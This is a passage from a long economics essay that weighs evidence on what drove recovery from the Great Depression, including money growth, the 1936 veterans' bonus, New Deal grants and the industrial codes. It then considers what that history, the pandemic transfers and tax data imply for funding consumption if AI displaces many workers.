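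Most of the new money came from gold. In January 1934 the government raised the price it paid for gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, and gold flowed in. Later, Europeans who feared a war moved their wealth to the United States. The Treasury let these inflows increase the money supply. Real interest rates had at times been above 15% in the early 1930s, when prices were falling, but were often around −10% in the mid-1930s. People began buying more cars and other durable goods in 1934, but spending on services did not pick up until 1935. This timing fits a fall in interest rates better than a general return of confidence.

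Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so Romer could not tell from the solution whether her method had left something out. She therefore repeated the calculation with other multipliers, including those from a model the Federal Reserve used for forecasting. The table gives her results in ordinary percentages. She reported differences in logarithms, which look larger when the gap is wide.

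| Multipliers used | Output in 1942 without the unusual money growth | Output in 1942 without the unusual budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Romer's estimates | nearly 40% lower | 1–2% lower |
| Half as large for money, twice as large for budgets | 22% lower | 3% lower |
| Federal Reserve model | 50% lower | 13% lower |

In the Federal Reserve model, a dollar of deficit has about nine times the effect that Romer estimated, but nearly all of the 13% comes from the start of the war. Output in 1941 would have been only 1% lower. The deficit usually changed by less than 1% of GNP from one year to the next, which is too little to produce a recovery with any plausible multiplier. This is the most secure part of Romer's argument, but it does not establish whether people spent the money they received.

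### What veterans did with the bonus

The best evidence on how far government spending raised consumption comes from the veterans' bonus of June 1936. The average veteran got $547, slightly more than a year's income per person and enough to buy the cheapest Ford. Veterans qualified by having served in World War I, almost twenty years earlier, so their payments did not depend on their finances in 1936.

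Hausman analyzed 2,745 responses, from 33 cities, to a large government survey of household spending over 12 months. The interviewers did not ask who was a veteran, so Hausman used the 1930 census, which recorded veteran status, to estimate the probability from each husband's age, race and location. A man of 42 was much more likely to have served than a man of 60. Households that reported after the bonus had spent more than those that reported before it. The difference was $198 where the husband had no chance of being a veteran and $601 where he was certain to be one. The additional $403 was 74% of the average bonus. Using other estimates of how much these households had received, Hausman found a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) between 0.6 and 0.75, and he kept that range in the version he published in 2016.

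The survey alone can't support such a narrow range. Only 766 households reported on a period that included the bonus, and the usual margin of error puts the $403 estimate anywhere from about $70 to $735. Other records make a figure near the middle more believable. New car sales in 1936 were higher in states with more veterans, by about 0.3 cars for each additional veteran. In an American Legion survey about plans for the bonus, 42,500 members expected to spend 63 cents of each dollar on goods, houses, farms or their own businesses, and to use most of the rest to pay old debts. Veterans cashed 80% of the bonds by the end of the year, though the bonds paid more interest than a savings account.

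Economists often expect people to save most of a large payment they can see coming, but Hausman suggests that many veterans had been waiting to buy a car. Lenders typically wanted a third of the price upfront and charged 20–40% interest, and fewer cars were on the road at the end of 1935 than in 1929. Veterans spent almost a quarter of the bonus on buying and running cars. They would probably have bought fewer cars with a second bonus in 1937.

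To estimate the bonus's effect on the whole economy, Hausman assumed that veterans spent 70 cents of each dollar and that each dollar spent raised output by about $1.70, a typical estimate for times when interest rates are near zero. Under these assumptions, each dollar of bonus added roughly $1.20 to output, and the whole bonus added 2.5 to 3 percentage points to growth in 1936, when GDP grew by 13.1%. If each dollar spent raised output by only 50 cents, the bonus would have added less than one point.

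Romer's small fiscal multiplier is hard to reconcile with a large effect from the 1936 veterans' bonus. Money growth slowed from 14% to 11% that year, so it does not easily explain why the economy sped up. But the bonus was paid only once, so even a large effect on that year's growth would have contributed little to the recovery over the decade.

### Comparing counties and states

As a group, the veterans were much like other men of their age, and the survey left out families on relief. For poorer people, the evidence comes from comparing places. Some counties received far more New Deal money per person than others, and if shops there sold more, the money may be the reason. But officials sent more relief to places with more unemployment, so a simple comparison could make relief look harmful. Researchers have to allow for how badly off each place already was, or find differences in funding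 that had some other cause, such as the president's need for a state's votes.

Fishback, Horrace and Kantor (2005), in *Did New Deal Grant Programs Stimulate Local Economies?*, compared grants with retail sales in every US county. An extra dollar per person of relief and public works spending was associated with 44 cents more in retail sales in 1939. Retail sales exclude rent, doctors' bills and most other services, and part of the public works money paid for cement and steel. A family living on $30 a month could also hardly have saved much. People who received wages or relief therefore probably spent well over 44 cents of each dollar.

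Payments to farmers seem to have reduced retail sales, probably because they cost sharecroppers and laborers work.

*The Multiplier for Federal Spending in the States During the Great Depression* (Fishback and Kachanovskaya, 2015) uses state-level data from 1930 to 1940. Each extra federal dollar raised income in the state by 40 to 96 cents, and people bought more cars. Their 2010 estimate was about $1.10, so the figure is sensitive to method. Relief payments count as income, so a figure below a dollar suggests that some other income in the state fell, or that part of the money went directly to suppliers outside the state.

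Neither version found an increase in private employment. Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, in *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, used monthly records from large cities and found that private employment fell after an increase in work relief, while private earnings rose. Perhaps some people preferred relief jobs to the worst private ones, so employers had to pay more to keep workers. Work relief gave people an income, but these results don't support the hope that their spending would soon lead private firms to hire more.

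That conclusion holds only locally, and a local multiplier can be very different from a national one. If veterans in every state had spent their whole bonus on cars built in Michigan, the country would have gained many jobs, but states with many veterans would have gained no more than states with few. A researcher comparing states would then have found no effect on employment. Something like this seems to have happened in 1936. Hausman found no link between a state's share of veterans and its job growth, while employment in Michigan rose by 23%, more than in any other state.

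Local figures can also be too high. An earlier version of the county study, Fishback, Horrace and Kantor (2001), found that some of the gains came at the expense of neighboring counties. A state also pays only a small part of the taxes that fund its grant, while the nation pays all of them. In notes from 2009, Fishback and Kachanovskaya call their estimate a multiplier for a "small open economy", one that buys much of what it needs from outside.

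### Farmers in the spring of 1933

The steepest part of the recovery came before the government had spent much on the New Deal. Industrial production rose by 57% between March and July 1933, according to *Recovery from the Great Depression* (Hausman, Rhode and Wieland, 2019). Roosevelt took the dollar off gold in April. As the dollar fell against other currencies, the dollar prices of cotton, wheat and other traded crops jumped. Car sales then rose faster in the states and counties that grew those crops.

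The response was stronger where farmers had heavy debts. Higher crop prices made fixed debts easier to repay, which is the reverse of debt deflation. A farmer who sold a crop for $500 and owed $300 on the mortgage had $200 left. If the price of the crop rose by 40%, the amount left doubled to $400.

Higher crop prices moved income from crop buyers to farmers. This could raise national spending only if farmers spent more of an extra dollar than the buyers would have. A comparison of counties cannot show whether they did, so Hausman and his colleagues had to assume it. An early version of their study attributed 30% or more of the spring 1933 recovery to farmers, according to the University of Michigan's *Joshua Hausman and Paul Rhode Release Study on the Recovery*. The automation argument depends on the same kind of difference in spending, but with income moving to people who would spend less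 of it. Hausman and his colleagues warn against treating 1933 as a general guide to what a change in monetary policy can do, because much depended on who gained from it.

### Whether higher wages helped

The industrial codes of 1933–35 were supposed to raise consumption at employers' expense. Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, argue that the codes delayed the recovery instead. Standard theory predicts low wages and rapid hiring when so many people are out of work. But output stayed far below its old trend, and real wages in several industries rose well above their old trend.

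In Cole and Ohanian's model, firms may fix prices together as long as they share the gains by paying their workers high wages. Suppose a steelworks would normally hire anyone who added at least 50 cents an hour to its revenue. If the agreed wage is 60 cents, it hires fewer people, and people who would gladly have worked for 50 cents stay unemployed. In an early version of their paper, Cole and Ohanian put most of the blame on this link between price-fixing and high wages, not on price-fixing itself. Together, the policies prolonged the Depression by about seven years, according to the account of their work in Reason's *A Newer Deal* (2009).

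Romer and Hausman call the same recovery spectacular. The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems, since output grew very fast but from a very low level. Cole and Ohanian also judge the recovery by the state of the economy in 1939, after a second recession had set it back.

In *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, Eggertsson (2012) answers that the codes raised output because interest rates were at zero and prices had been falling. Even at a zero interest rate, the real rate is high when people expect prices to keep falling. If the codes lead them to expect prices to rise 2% a year instead, the real rate drops to −2%, and it makes sense to buy a car or a machine now. In normal times a central bank would raise interest rates in response, leaving only the damage from higher costs.

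In Eggertsson's model, people spend more because they expect prices to rise, whether or not workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do. The model therefore does not support the purchasing-power doctrine.

Other economists doubt the mechanism. Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib, agrees that expected inflation helped the recovery when it came from a cheaper dollar, but not when it came from policies that raised production costs. Ji (2021), in *The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited*, notes that the same kind of model has a second equilibrium in which the codes reduce output.

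The timing also gives Eggertsson's argument little support. Prices and production rose sharply in the spring of 1933, before the first codes, and production fell sharply in the second half of the year as the codes spread. People may have expected the codes, but the dollar's fall is a simpler explanation for the spring rise.

Cole and Ohanian's case has a similar weakness. *The Impact of Cartelization, Money, and Productivity Shocks on the International Great Depression* blames cartel policies for most of the Depression in the United States, Germany, Italy and Australia. Cole and Ohanian infer the effect of the cartels from a gap in the labor market that a tax on labor would also produce, so their estimate may include other causes of high wages or low hiring. The codes may well have eliminated some jobs, but blaming them for seven lost years is a much bolder claim and leaves little room for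 the effects of the banks and the gold standard.

### The relapse of 1937–38

Real GDP grew by 13% in 1936 and 5% in 1937, then fell by 3.4% in 1938. New car sales dropped from 3.5 million to 1.9 million, and the stock market lost almost half its value. Because the veterans' bonus had ended and Social Security taxes had begun, the recession can look like proof that the economy shrinks when the state stops supporting consumers.

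Hausman thinks those two changes contributed to the recession but cannot account for it alone. They took nearly 3% of GDP out of private incomes, which would have cut spending by about 3.5% on the assumptions that Hausman used for the bonus. That is small beside a swing from 13% growth to a 3.4% fall, and much of the cut should have come in 1937, when the economy was still growing.

Monetary policy tightened at almost the same time. Between August 1936 and May 1937 the Federal Reserve doubled the share of deposits that banks had to keep in reserve. Banks held far more than the minimum, and officials thought the increase would only tie up idle money. But a bank with $100 of deposits and $35 in reserve would have had $20 to spare when the requirement was $15, and only $5 when it rose to $30. Friedman and Schwartz argued that banks wanted the larger cushion after the panics of 1930–33 and cut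 their lending to rebuild it. Later research, which Hausman accepts, suggests that the direct effect of the higher requirement was small.

The economist Douglas Irwin blames the Treasury instead. In December 1936 it began to sterilize gold inflows, paying for new gold by borrowing so that the gold no longer added to the money supply. Rising wholesale prices had worried officials, and the bonus had probably helped push those prices up. Irwin's explanation fits well with Romer's account of the recovery, because sterilization cut off the main source of new money.

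Eggertsson and Pugsley argue that officials' statements mattered as much as their actions. Roosevelt and the Federal Reserve gave such confusing signals about whether they still wanted prices to rise that people began to expect deflation, which raised real interest rates. Higher costs may also have contributed. Hausman estimates that higher car prices, which followed the unionization of the auto industry, reduced economic growth by more than a percentage point. Romer objects to explanations based on wages because wholesale prices fell by 9.4% between 1937 and 1938, when higher costs should have raised them. This rules out higher costs as the main cause, but they could still have contributed.

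All of this happened within about a year, so one recession cannot show how much each change mattered. It also cannot confirm Romer's multipliers, because she used it to calculate them. The rebound is just as hard to interpret, because in April 1938 Roosevelt asked for new spending, the Federal Reserve lowered the reserve requirements, and the Treasury released the gold it had sterilized. Output then grew by more than 10% a year until 1941.

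### Full employment without consumer goods

At the start of 1939, about 12% of the labor force was unemployed and another 5% was on work relief, according to the Cato Institute. Output returned to its old trend only in 1942. Romer points out that most of the recovery came before war spending was large enough to explain it, though the war had already helped by driving European gold to the United States.

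The war showed how an economy can employ almost everyone while consumers buy only about half of what it makes. The government ordered ships, aircraft and ammunition, and firms hired people to make them. These workers earned good wages but could not spend them freely. Carmakers stopped producing for civilians in early 1942, and the government rationed meat, sugar and gasoline. Higher taxes took part of people's pay, and in 1944 households saved about a quarter of what was left, much of it in war bonds. Consumption fell from 72% of GDP in 1939 to less than half in 1944, when the government bought about as much as households did.

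In peacetime, such heavy saving would have left firms with unsold goods. But during the war the government borrowed the savings and spent them, so firms lost no sales. Rationing was necessary because people had more money than there were goods to buy.

Cullen and Fishback (2006), in *The Implications of WWII Spending for Local Economic Activity, 1939–1958*, found that retail sales grew virtually no faster in places with more war spending per person. Comparing this with the New Deal's 44 cents is not quite fair, because they measured sales in 1948 and later, after most of the war orders had ended.

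Official figures show real GNP falling by 12% in 1946, which would make it the worst single year on record. The Hoover Institution calls this a flaw in the statistics, since people who lived through that year remember a boom. Households bought the cars and houses they had gone without, and demand did not collapse when the government stopped buying weapons. But they were partly spending wages that the government had paid them during the war.

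### How much money it would have taken

Romer estimates that output in 1937 was still about 23% below its trend, a gap of roughly $28 billion a year. Hausman's assumptions imply that each dollar of the bonus added $1.20 to output. If every dollar of transfers had done the same, closing the gap would have taken about $23 billion in one year, or 13 times the bonus. The Townsend Plan would have cost almost exactly as much, but it would have been funded by taxes, whereas the government would have had to borrow the money to close the gap.

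The true figure could easily be higher, because veterans would not have spent a thirteenth bonus as readily as the first. It could also be lower if such a large program had convinced people that prices and incomes were going to rise. Eggertsson has argued that even Roosevelt's modest deficits helped by making his promise to raise prices believable. If so, public spending and loose monetary policy both contributed to the recovery, and nobody can neatly separate their effects.

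The federal deficit never went much above 5% of GDP in the 1930s. In 1943, when the government was paying for a war, it was more than a quarter of GDP.

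## Where the comparison with an AI-driven economy fails

The New Deal never spent enough to close the gap between what Americans bought and what they could produce. In 2026, several politicians and an AI company have still presented it as a model for a country that loses jobs to AI. Most of them want similar jobs programs or a similar safety net, and say little about consumer demand.

### Calls for another New Deal

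In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a set of policy ideas. The company credits the New Deal and earlier reforms with helping to "modernize the social contract" for a world of electricity, engines and mass production, in a passage quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. It is referring to lasting institutions, such as labor protections and social insurance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the ideas to the New Deal in an interview, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro's *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (2026) praises the plan's deregulation but dismisses its redistribution as an old idea that has already failed. Altman has since said he no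 longer expects a "jobs apocalypse", according to Fathom's *Old Playbooks, New Disruption*.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, fears unemployment on the scale of the Depression and proposes a tax on AI to pay for a jobs program like the WPA. In August he and two colleagues introduced a bill to create a new WPA, the Work Protection Administration. According to his office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the agency would fund work on housing, infrastructure and care, and the tax rate would rise if unemployment did.

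Casar says the WPA helped pull the country out of the Depression. It gave millions of people an income, but Romer credits most of the recovery to growth in the money supply.

In *AI for the People* (2026), Ro Khanna, a congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, calls for a Future Workforce Administration and a program as bold as Roosevelt's. *In steel country, Silicon Valley's Ro Khanna pitches AI safeguards* (Geanous) reports that he wants the government to hire 1 million people. At its peak, the WPA employed about 6% of the labor force, which would be roughly 10 million people today. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party, also prefers union jobs to a cash dividend, according to *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (Mother Jones, 2026).

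Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, makes the fullest case for jobs over cash in *On AI* (Sperling 2026). He recalls that Roosevelt chose work programs although his aides told him that checks would be cheaper. Sperling argues that people want to contribute, that full employment helps workers win higher wages, and that equal payments to everyone would leave less money for creating jobs. He also cites evidence that men who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. This evidence is a good argument for the CCC, but its members soon entered a labor market that badly needed them, and the evidence has little to do with whether firms have customers.

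Jim Shelton, a former Obama official, prefers a parallel with the 1890s. In *Former Obama official on AI anxiety and the depression nobody remembers* (Shelton, 2026), he describes unemployment rising from 3% to 18% in two years as machines replaced workers. But that depression began with a financial panic in 1893, in which railroads and hundreds of banks failed and investors feared that the United States would leave the gold standard. It is therefore a weak example of machines destroying demand, for the same reason as the 1930s.

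The forecasts behind these comparisons are mostly milder than the Depression. Casar cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose best-known forecast, from May 2025, was 10–20% unemployment within one to five years. That range includes the rates of the late 1930s, but not the 24.9% of 1933. The 10.2% unemployment in Citrini's hypothetical scenario is close to the Great Recession's peak, as Noahpinion points out.

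### Then and now

An AI-driven economy could have an unemployment rate similar to that of the 1930s and still need a different response from the state. The right response depends on why people have stopped buying, how much the economy can produce, and whether employers will want workers again.

| | The 1930s | An AI-driven economy | Effect on state support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the shortfall | Bank failures, shrinking money and credit | Income shifts to people who spend less of it | Harder to end |
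| Profits | Disappeared | Would probably rise | Easier to fund |
| Capacity | Idle | Growing | Less inflation, but larger sums |
| Need for workers | Returned by the early 1940s | Might not return | Harder, perhaps permanent |
| Money | Tied to gold until 1933 | Central bank can create it | Easier |
| Benefit systems | Very few before 1935 | Already exist | Easier to start |
| Federal debt | 16% of GDP in 1929 | About 100% of GDP | Harder to fund by borrowing |

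The first and most important difference from the 1930s is how long the central bank would have to act. In a banking panic, it can lend to the banks until people trust them again, and then the emergency is over. If income has moved to owners who save much of it, there is no panic to stop, so the central bank would have to keep interest rates lower for as long as the owners kept saving. It would also have to cut rates again after each further shift of income.

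In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman thinks the shift alone would not cause a recession, because AI would lower prices and people whose jobs were safe could buy more. In his view, demand would fall only if the people and firms that lost out were deep in debt and had to cut spending by more than the winners raised theirs, and he sees no evidence of that. He can't think of a case in which new technology caused a crisis by wiping out an industry. Streaming destroyed video rental stores within a few years without causing one, and the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

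Krugman is right that debt would make a slump much worse, but he is too quick to rule out other causes. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers have no debts, but automation still causes a slump if the central bank doesn't cut interest rates. Video stores were a tiny part of the economy, and their staff could look for work in other shops, whereas AI might affect many occupations at once.

His example of the 1990s suggests that 1929 is better compared with a collapse in AI investment. If investors decided that AI companies had built too many data centers, share prices would drop, lenders would lose money and construction would stop. That would resemble the start of the Depression, but it would happen because AI had earned too little, whereas Ford and Citrini worry about the effects of AI working very well.

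Inequality is a weaker parallel. The richest 1% of American households received 20.2% of income in 2024, close to their 22.2% share in 1929, according to Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026). But unequal incomes probably did not cause the crash of 1929, so the similarity is weak evidence that another crash is coming.

### More profit and more goods

American corporations as a group lost money in 1933, so even a high tax on profits would have raised very little. Automation would probably raise profits, and the state could tax them, although it would lose revenue from taxes on wages. A rich country with badly distributed income has an easier problem than one whose income has nearly halved.

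In the 1930s, the gap between what the economy could produce and what was bought was roughly the output of factories that already stood idle. In an automated economy, that gap could widen every year as capacity grows. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and sells all of them. AI then raises what it can produce by 10% a year, while private spending grows by 3% a year. The gap is $7 after one year and nearly $24 after three. Ignoring any multiplier, the state would have to add more than three times as much spending to fill the gap in the third year as in the first.

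But by then the economy could produce $133 of goods, and private buyers would want only $109 of them. The state could give the rest to people without wages, and nobody else would have to consume less. In that respect, supporting consumption would be easier than in almost any earlier period.

### Support that might never end

The New Deal's job programs could be temporary because employers eventually wanted the workers back. Falk and Tsoukalas note in *The AI Layoff Trap* that automation has historically created new tasks and occupations to offset the ones it eliminated, though over the past four decades the new work has not always kept up. Amodei thinks AI's disruption of the labor market could be larger and last longer than earlier ones, according to Fortune (2026).

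Anthropic (2026) builds its policy framework around this uncertainty. After a temporary shock, the state can borrow to support incomes until people find work. If demand for human labor stays much lower, the state needs a lasting source of revenue to fund continued support. The framework's three tiers cover unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. In the third, the economy would produce more than ever while people searched for work for years. The 1930s offer no example of this, because high unemployment coincided with low output for most of the decade.

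Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm later, because they strengthen the link between income and employment when society may need to loosen it. Sperling and Casar want to preserve that link. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Anthropic also favors public spending on care and other work with people, and a government can employ people permanently, as it does teachers. But it could not copy the WPA's low pay and time limits, which were meant to push people towards ordinary jobs and would keep them poor if those jobs no longer existed.

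Social Security is a better precedent for lasting job loss because it pays people every month for the rest of their lives without expecting them to work again. OpenAI's comparison with the New Deal, which stresses permanent institutions, therefore fits mass automation better than Casar's does, even though Casar is clearer about the danger. If AI instead causes several bad years and then new kinds of work appear, a jobs program would fit better.

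### Faster help, with gaps

Governments can now act much faster than they did in 1930. The Federal Reserve doesn't have to defend a gold price, and federal deposit insurance gives most people no reason to rush to withdraw their money. In March 2020 the Fed cut its main interest rate to almost zero in less than two weeks. Some support also needs no new law, because people who lose their jobs pay less income tax and can claim unemployment insurance, which usually replaces about half of their wage.

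Citadel Securities expects democratic governments to step in before a slump could last. The 1930s are a reason not to rely on that, because the United States was a democracy then too and left much of the shortfall in demand unfilled for ten years. The response to the pandemic supports Citadel Securities' view, but falling output made that emergency obvious. A government might respond more slowly if GDP and share prices were at record highs.

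Unemployment insurance is also a poor match for permanent job loss, since benefits usually run out after six months. A program created in 1970 extends them when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic says it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, some states with old computer systems took months to carry these out and made billions of dollars in improper payments. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set threshold.

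A threshold based on GDP might never be met in a jobless boom, and one based on unemployment would miss people who had stopped looking for work. Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger, but also watch wages, the labor share and the fraction of people who have or want a job.

The government's main disadvantage compared with the 1930s is its debt. Anthropic points out that high deficits and recent inflation could limit how much the government can spend. But if demand were too low, interest rates would probably fall, making borrowing cheaper. High debt is a bigger obstacle when people have lost their incomes but total spending is still strong, because interest rates could then stay high.

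### When the state replaced wages

Some lessons of the 1930s do not depend on the gold standard or bank failures. Spending can stay below an economy's capacity for more than a decade, people who need money mostly spend it, and ending support early probably does harm. The pandemic gives better evidence on several of these points, because the government replaced lost wages on a huge scale and researchers could follow people's bank accounts almost week by week.

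Between February and April 2020, American employers cut about 22 million jobs, one in seven. Unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8%, and total wages fell by about a tenth. Yet household income after taxes was more than a tenth higher in April than in February. Congress had added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July and extended benefits to many self-employed people. It also sent most adults $1,200, then $600 the next winter and $1,400 in the spring of 2021. The three rounds of payments cost about $800 billion.

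The $600 weekly supplement was a flat amount partly because many states' computers could not calculate a different one for each person. A cashier who had earned $600 a week might have qualified for an ordinary benefit of $300, and with the supplement received $900. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated in 2020 that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more in benefits than their lost jobs had paid. At the median, benefits replaced 145% of lost pay. The Census Bureau's broader poverty measure, which counts government benefits as income, fell from about 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020.

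People without jobs spent much of this money. Ganong and colleagues found that in the spring of 2020, employed households spent about 10% less than before the pandemic, while those receiving unemployment benefits spent about 10% more than before they lost their jobs. Households still waiting for benefits cut spending by about 20%. When the $600 supplement ended, recipients reduced their spending by 14% in a month and used up about two-thirds of the savings they had built up. They later found that the supplement only slightly affected how quickly people found jobs. Anthropic relies on this research when it argues that longer benefits help families buy essentials without doing much to discourage them from looking for work.

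Better-off households spent much less of their payments than poorer ones, which is consistent with what the models of automation assume. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues tracked card spending by neighborhood and estimated that households earning over $78,000 spent only about $45 of the $600 payment of January 2021 in the first weeks.

Chetty and colleagues also found that the first stimulus payments raised spending sharply but created few jobs right away, because people spent the money on goods, while most of the layoffs had been at businesses that sold services such as restaurant meals and haircuts. This problem would be worse in an automated economy. If machines made most of what people bought, transfers could keep sales high without bringing back many jobs.

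Some states then ended the federal benefits early, in June 2021, partly to push people back to work. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues compared people who had been receiving benefits in these states with similar people elsewhere. By early August, the cuts had reduced benefits by an average of $278 a week, raised earnings by only $14 and lowered spending by $145. About one in eight people who lost their benefits found a job as a result. Employers were hiring quickly that summer, so the result would probably have been worse in an economy with few vacancies.

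This was still a test under special conditions. Nearly four-fifths of the unemployed in April 2020 said their layoff was temporary, so they could spend with some confidence that their pay would return. Lockdowns also prevented people from spending on many things, and households saved about a third of their income that month. People living on a permanent transfer would face no lockdown, but they also couldn't expect to return to work. Having no prospect of a job would give them reason to be careful, though they would have less reason to save the payments if they trusted them to continue.

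The federal deficit was also far larger than in the 1930s, when it reached little more than 5% of GDP under Roosevelt. It was about 15% in the 2020 budget year and 12% in the next. Output passed its pre-pandemic level by early 2021. Transfers were only part of the reason for this fast recovery, since most businesses could reopen once the lockdowns ended.

### Why prices rose, and whether they would again

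US consumer price inflation rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to 9.1% in June 2022. Estimates of the transfers' contribution vary. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with other rich countries that had given households less, and concluded in 2022 that fiscal support may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. They also thought the economy might have slid into deflation without it. Julian di Giovanni and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of US inflation to strong demand, and at least half of that, or at least about a third of the total, to fiscal stimulus.

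In 2023, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard gave the transfers a smaller direct role, tracing most of the early rise in prices to energy, food and shortages of particular goods. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because people with extra money helped cause the shortages by buying so many goods at once. A contribution of around a third is plausible, but no estimate can cleanly separate price rises caused by a shortage of cars from those caused by extra demand for them.

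Carmakers, for example, could not get enough computer chips, so they built fewer cars just as many households had the cash to buy one. The extra money could not relieve the chip shortage, so much of it went into higher prices. Used cars cost 45% more in June 2021 than a year earlier.

A simple example shows why abundance would change this. Suppose an economy can produce $100 of goods at current prices. If shortages cut that to $97 while transfers raise spending to $105, prices have to rise by about 8%. Now suppose automation raises capacity to $130, but private buyers spend only $110. The state can add $20 without any general rise in prices, because total spending would then equal capacity. If it adds $40, spending exceeds capacity and prices rise by about 15%. Transfers cause inflation when they push spending beyond what the economy can make, whether machines or people do the work.

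Citadel Securities similarly describes AI as a positive supply shock, which lowers costs and raises what the economy can produce. But it expects investment in AI to be inflationary in the near term. AI also wouldn't make everything abundant. People living on transfers would still need housing, and machines can't produce more land in central Boston. If payments only replaced lost wages, tenants would have no more money for rent than before. If payments exceeded lost wages, as they did for most people in 2020, landlords could take part of the difference wherever builders couldn't add homes.

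Timing could be a bigger problem than land. The machines can't produce goods to absorb the extra spending until they are built, and in the meantime chipmakers, builders and power companies are competing for scarce materials and workers. Inflation is already high and unemployment is low, so if the government borrowed now to make payments like those of 2021, it would probably add to inflation. Anthropic says that if job losses coincided with continued inflation, the government should favor measures that need no new spending. People who lost their wages would then get less help than those who lost theirs in 2020, even if AI later produced more than enough for everyone.

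## How consumption could be paid for without wages

If people are to keep buying without wages, the money has to reach them some other way. Imas's example with two groups shows roughly how much they would need. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, owners spend 20 cents, and baseline consumption is $40 once AI has made goods cheaper. To sell $100 of output, firms need people to spend another $60 out of their incomes. If x is the share of all income that reaches workers,

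0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.6,

so x is about 57%. Wages supply only 5%, so transfers from owners have to supply the other 52%.

In the United States, 52% of GDP is more than $16 trillion a year, or nearly $50,000 a person. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put all American taxes at about 25% of GDP. Existing transfers, mostly Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, are about 15%. As shares of national income, which leaves out the wear on machines and buildings, taxes are about 30% and transfers about 18%. The new transfers would therefore cost far more than all the taxes Americans now pay, and the state would also have to fund other services, such as schools and the army.

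This example is only an illustration, because a labor share of 5% is far below what economists expect any time soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labor share in that scenario falls only from 60% to 45%, and at 45% Imas's example would require transfers of 12% of income. The transfers could also be smaller if cheaper goods raised baseline consumption further. With baseline consumption at $57, transfers of 28% of income would be enough even if the labor share were 5%.

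On the other hand, $100 is a low target, since it only matches the economy's output before AI. If the economy could now produce $200 and baseline consumption stayed at $40, workers would need about 86% of all income for firms to sell everything.

### Taxes that disappear with the jobs

The state would need this money just as its main source of revenue was shrinking. Taxes on labor supply about two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND. A Brookings article puts the share at about three quarters, and *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), the RAND report behind the brief, gives 84% for 2024. But the 84% covers payroll taxes and all individual income taxes, including those on dividends and capital gains, so two-thirds is probably closer.

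Wenger reports an estimate that AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts and software developers would lose the most hours, and the government would lose a lot of revenue because high earners like these pay so much of the income tax.

In RAND's analysis, the loss depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on whether AI suppliers can charge monopoly prices. A simple example shows why. Suppose a worker earns $100 and pays $40 in tax, and the tax rate on profits is 20%. AI then takes over the job at almost no cost. The government's revenue from this worker and the resulting profit would be:

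| | Worker finds an equally paid job | Worker finds no job |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers keep the savings as profit | $60 | $20 |
| Competition passes the savings to customers | $40 | $0 |

These tax rates are hypothetical, but Price and Suresh do find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labor. They add that even if displaced workers eventually found work at similar pay, the government would first lose as much revenue as in a recession. Raising revenue would be hardest if competition wiped out the profits. Customers would be better off, but no company would have a large profit to tax, and falling prices would reduce the dollar value of everything else the government taxes.

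Other forecasts show AI raising revenue. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth would bring in up to $216 billion more federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Iselin told the news site Axios, in *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), that without big changes to taxes on capital, the government would still be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table". The Yale and RAND findings are compatible, because taxes can take a smaller share of a much larger income and still raise more money. But $216 billion is little more than 1% of the $16 trillion in the example.

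Another group of economists worked out four scenarios in which AI leaves the national debt 39–49% of GDP lower after 30 years than it would be without AI, according to an interview with one of them by Harvard's graduate school (GSAS). Most of the improvement comes from benefits growing more slowly than GDP, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. Social Security, for instance, raises retired people's pensions in line with prices, not wages. The state therefore pays out a smaller share of the economy's income, whereas Imas's example requires it to pay out a larger one. Even with this improvement, the debt keeps rising relative to GDP. A 2026 article in Reason argues that adding 2 or 3 percentage points to productivity growth would still not come close to balancing the budget.

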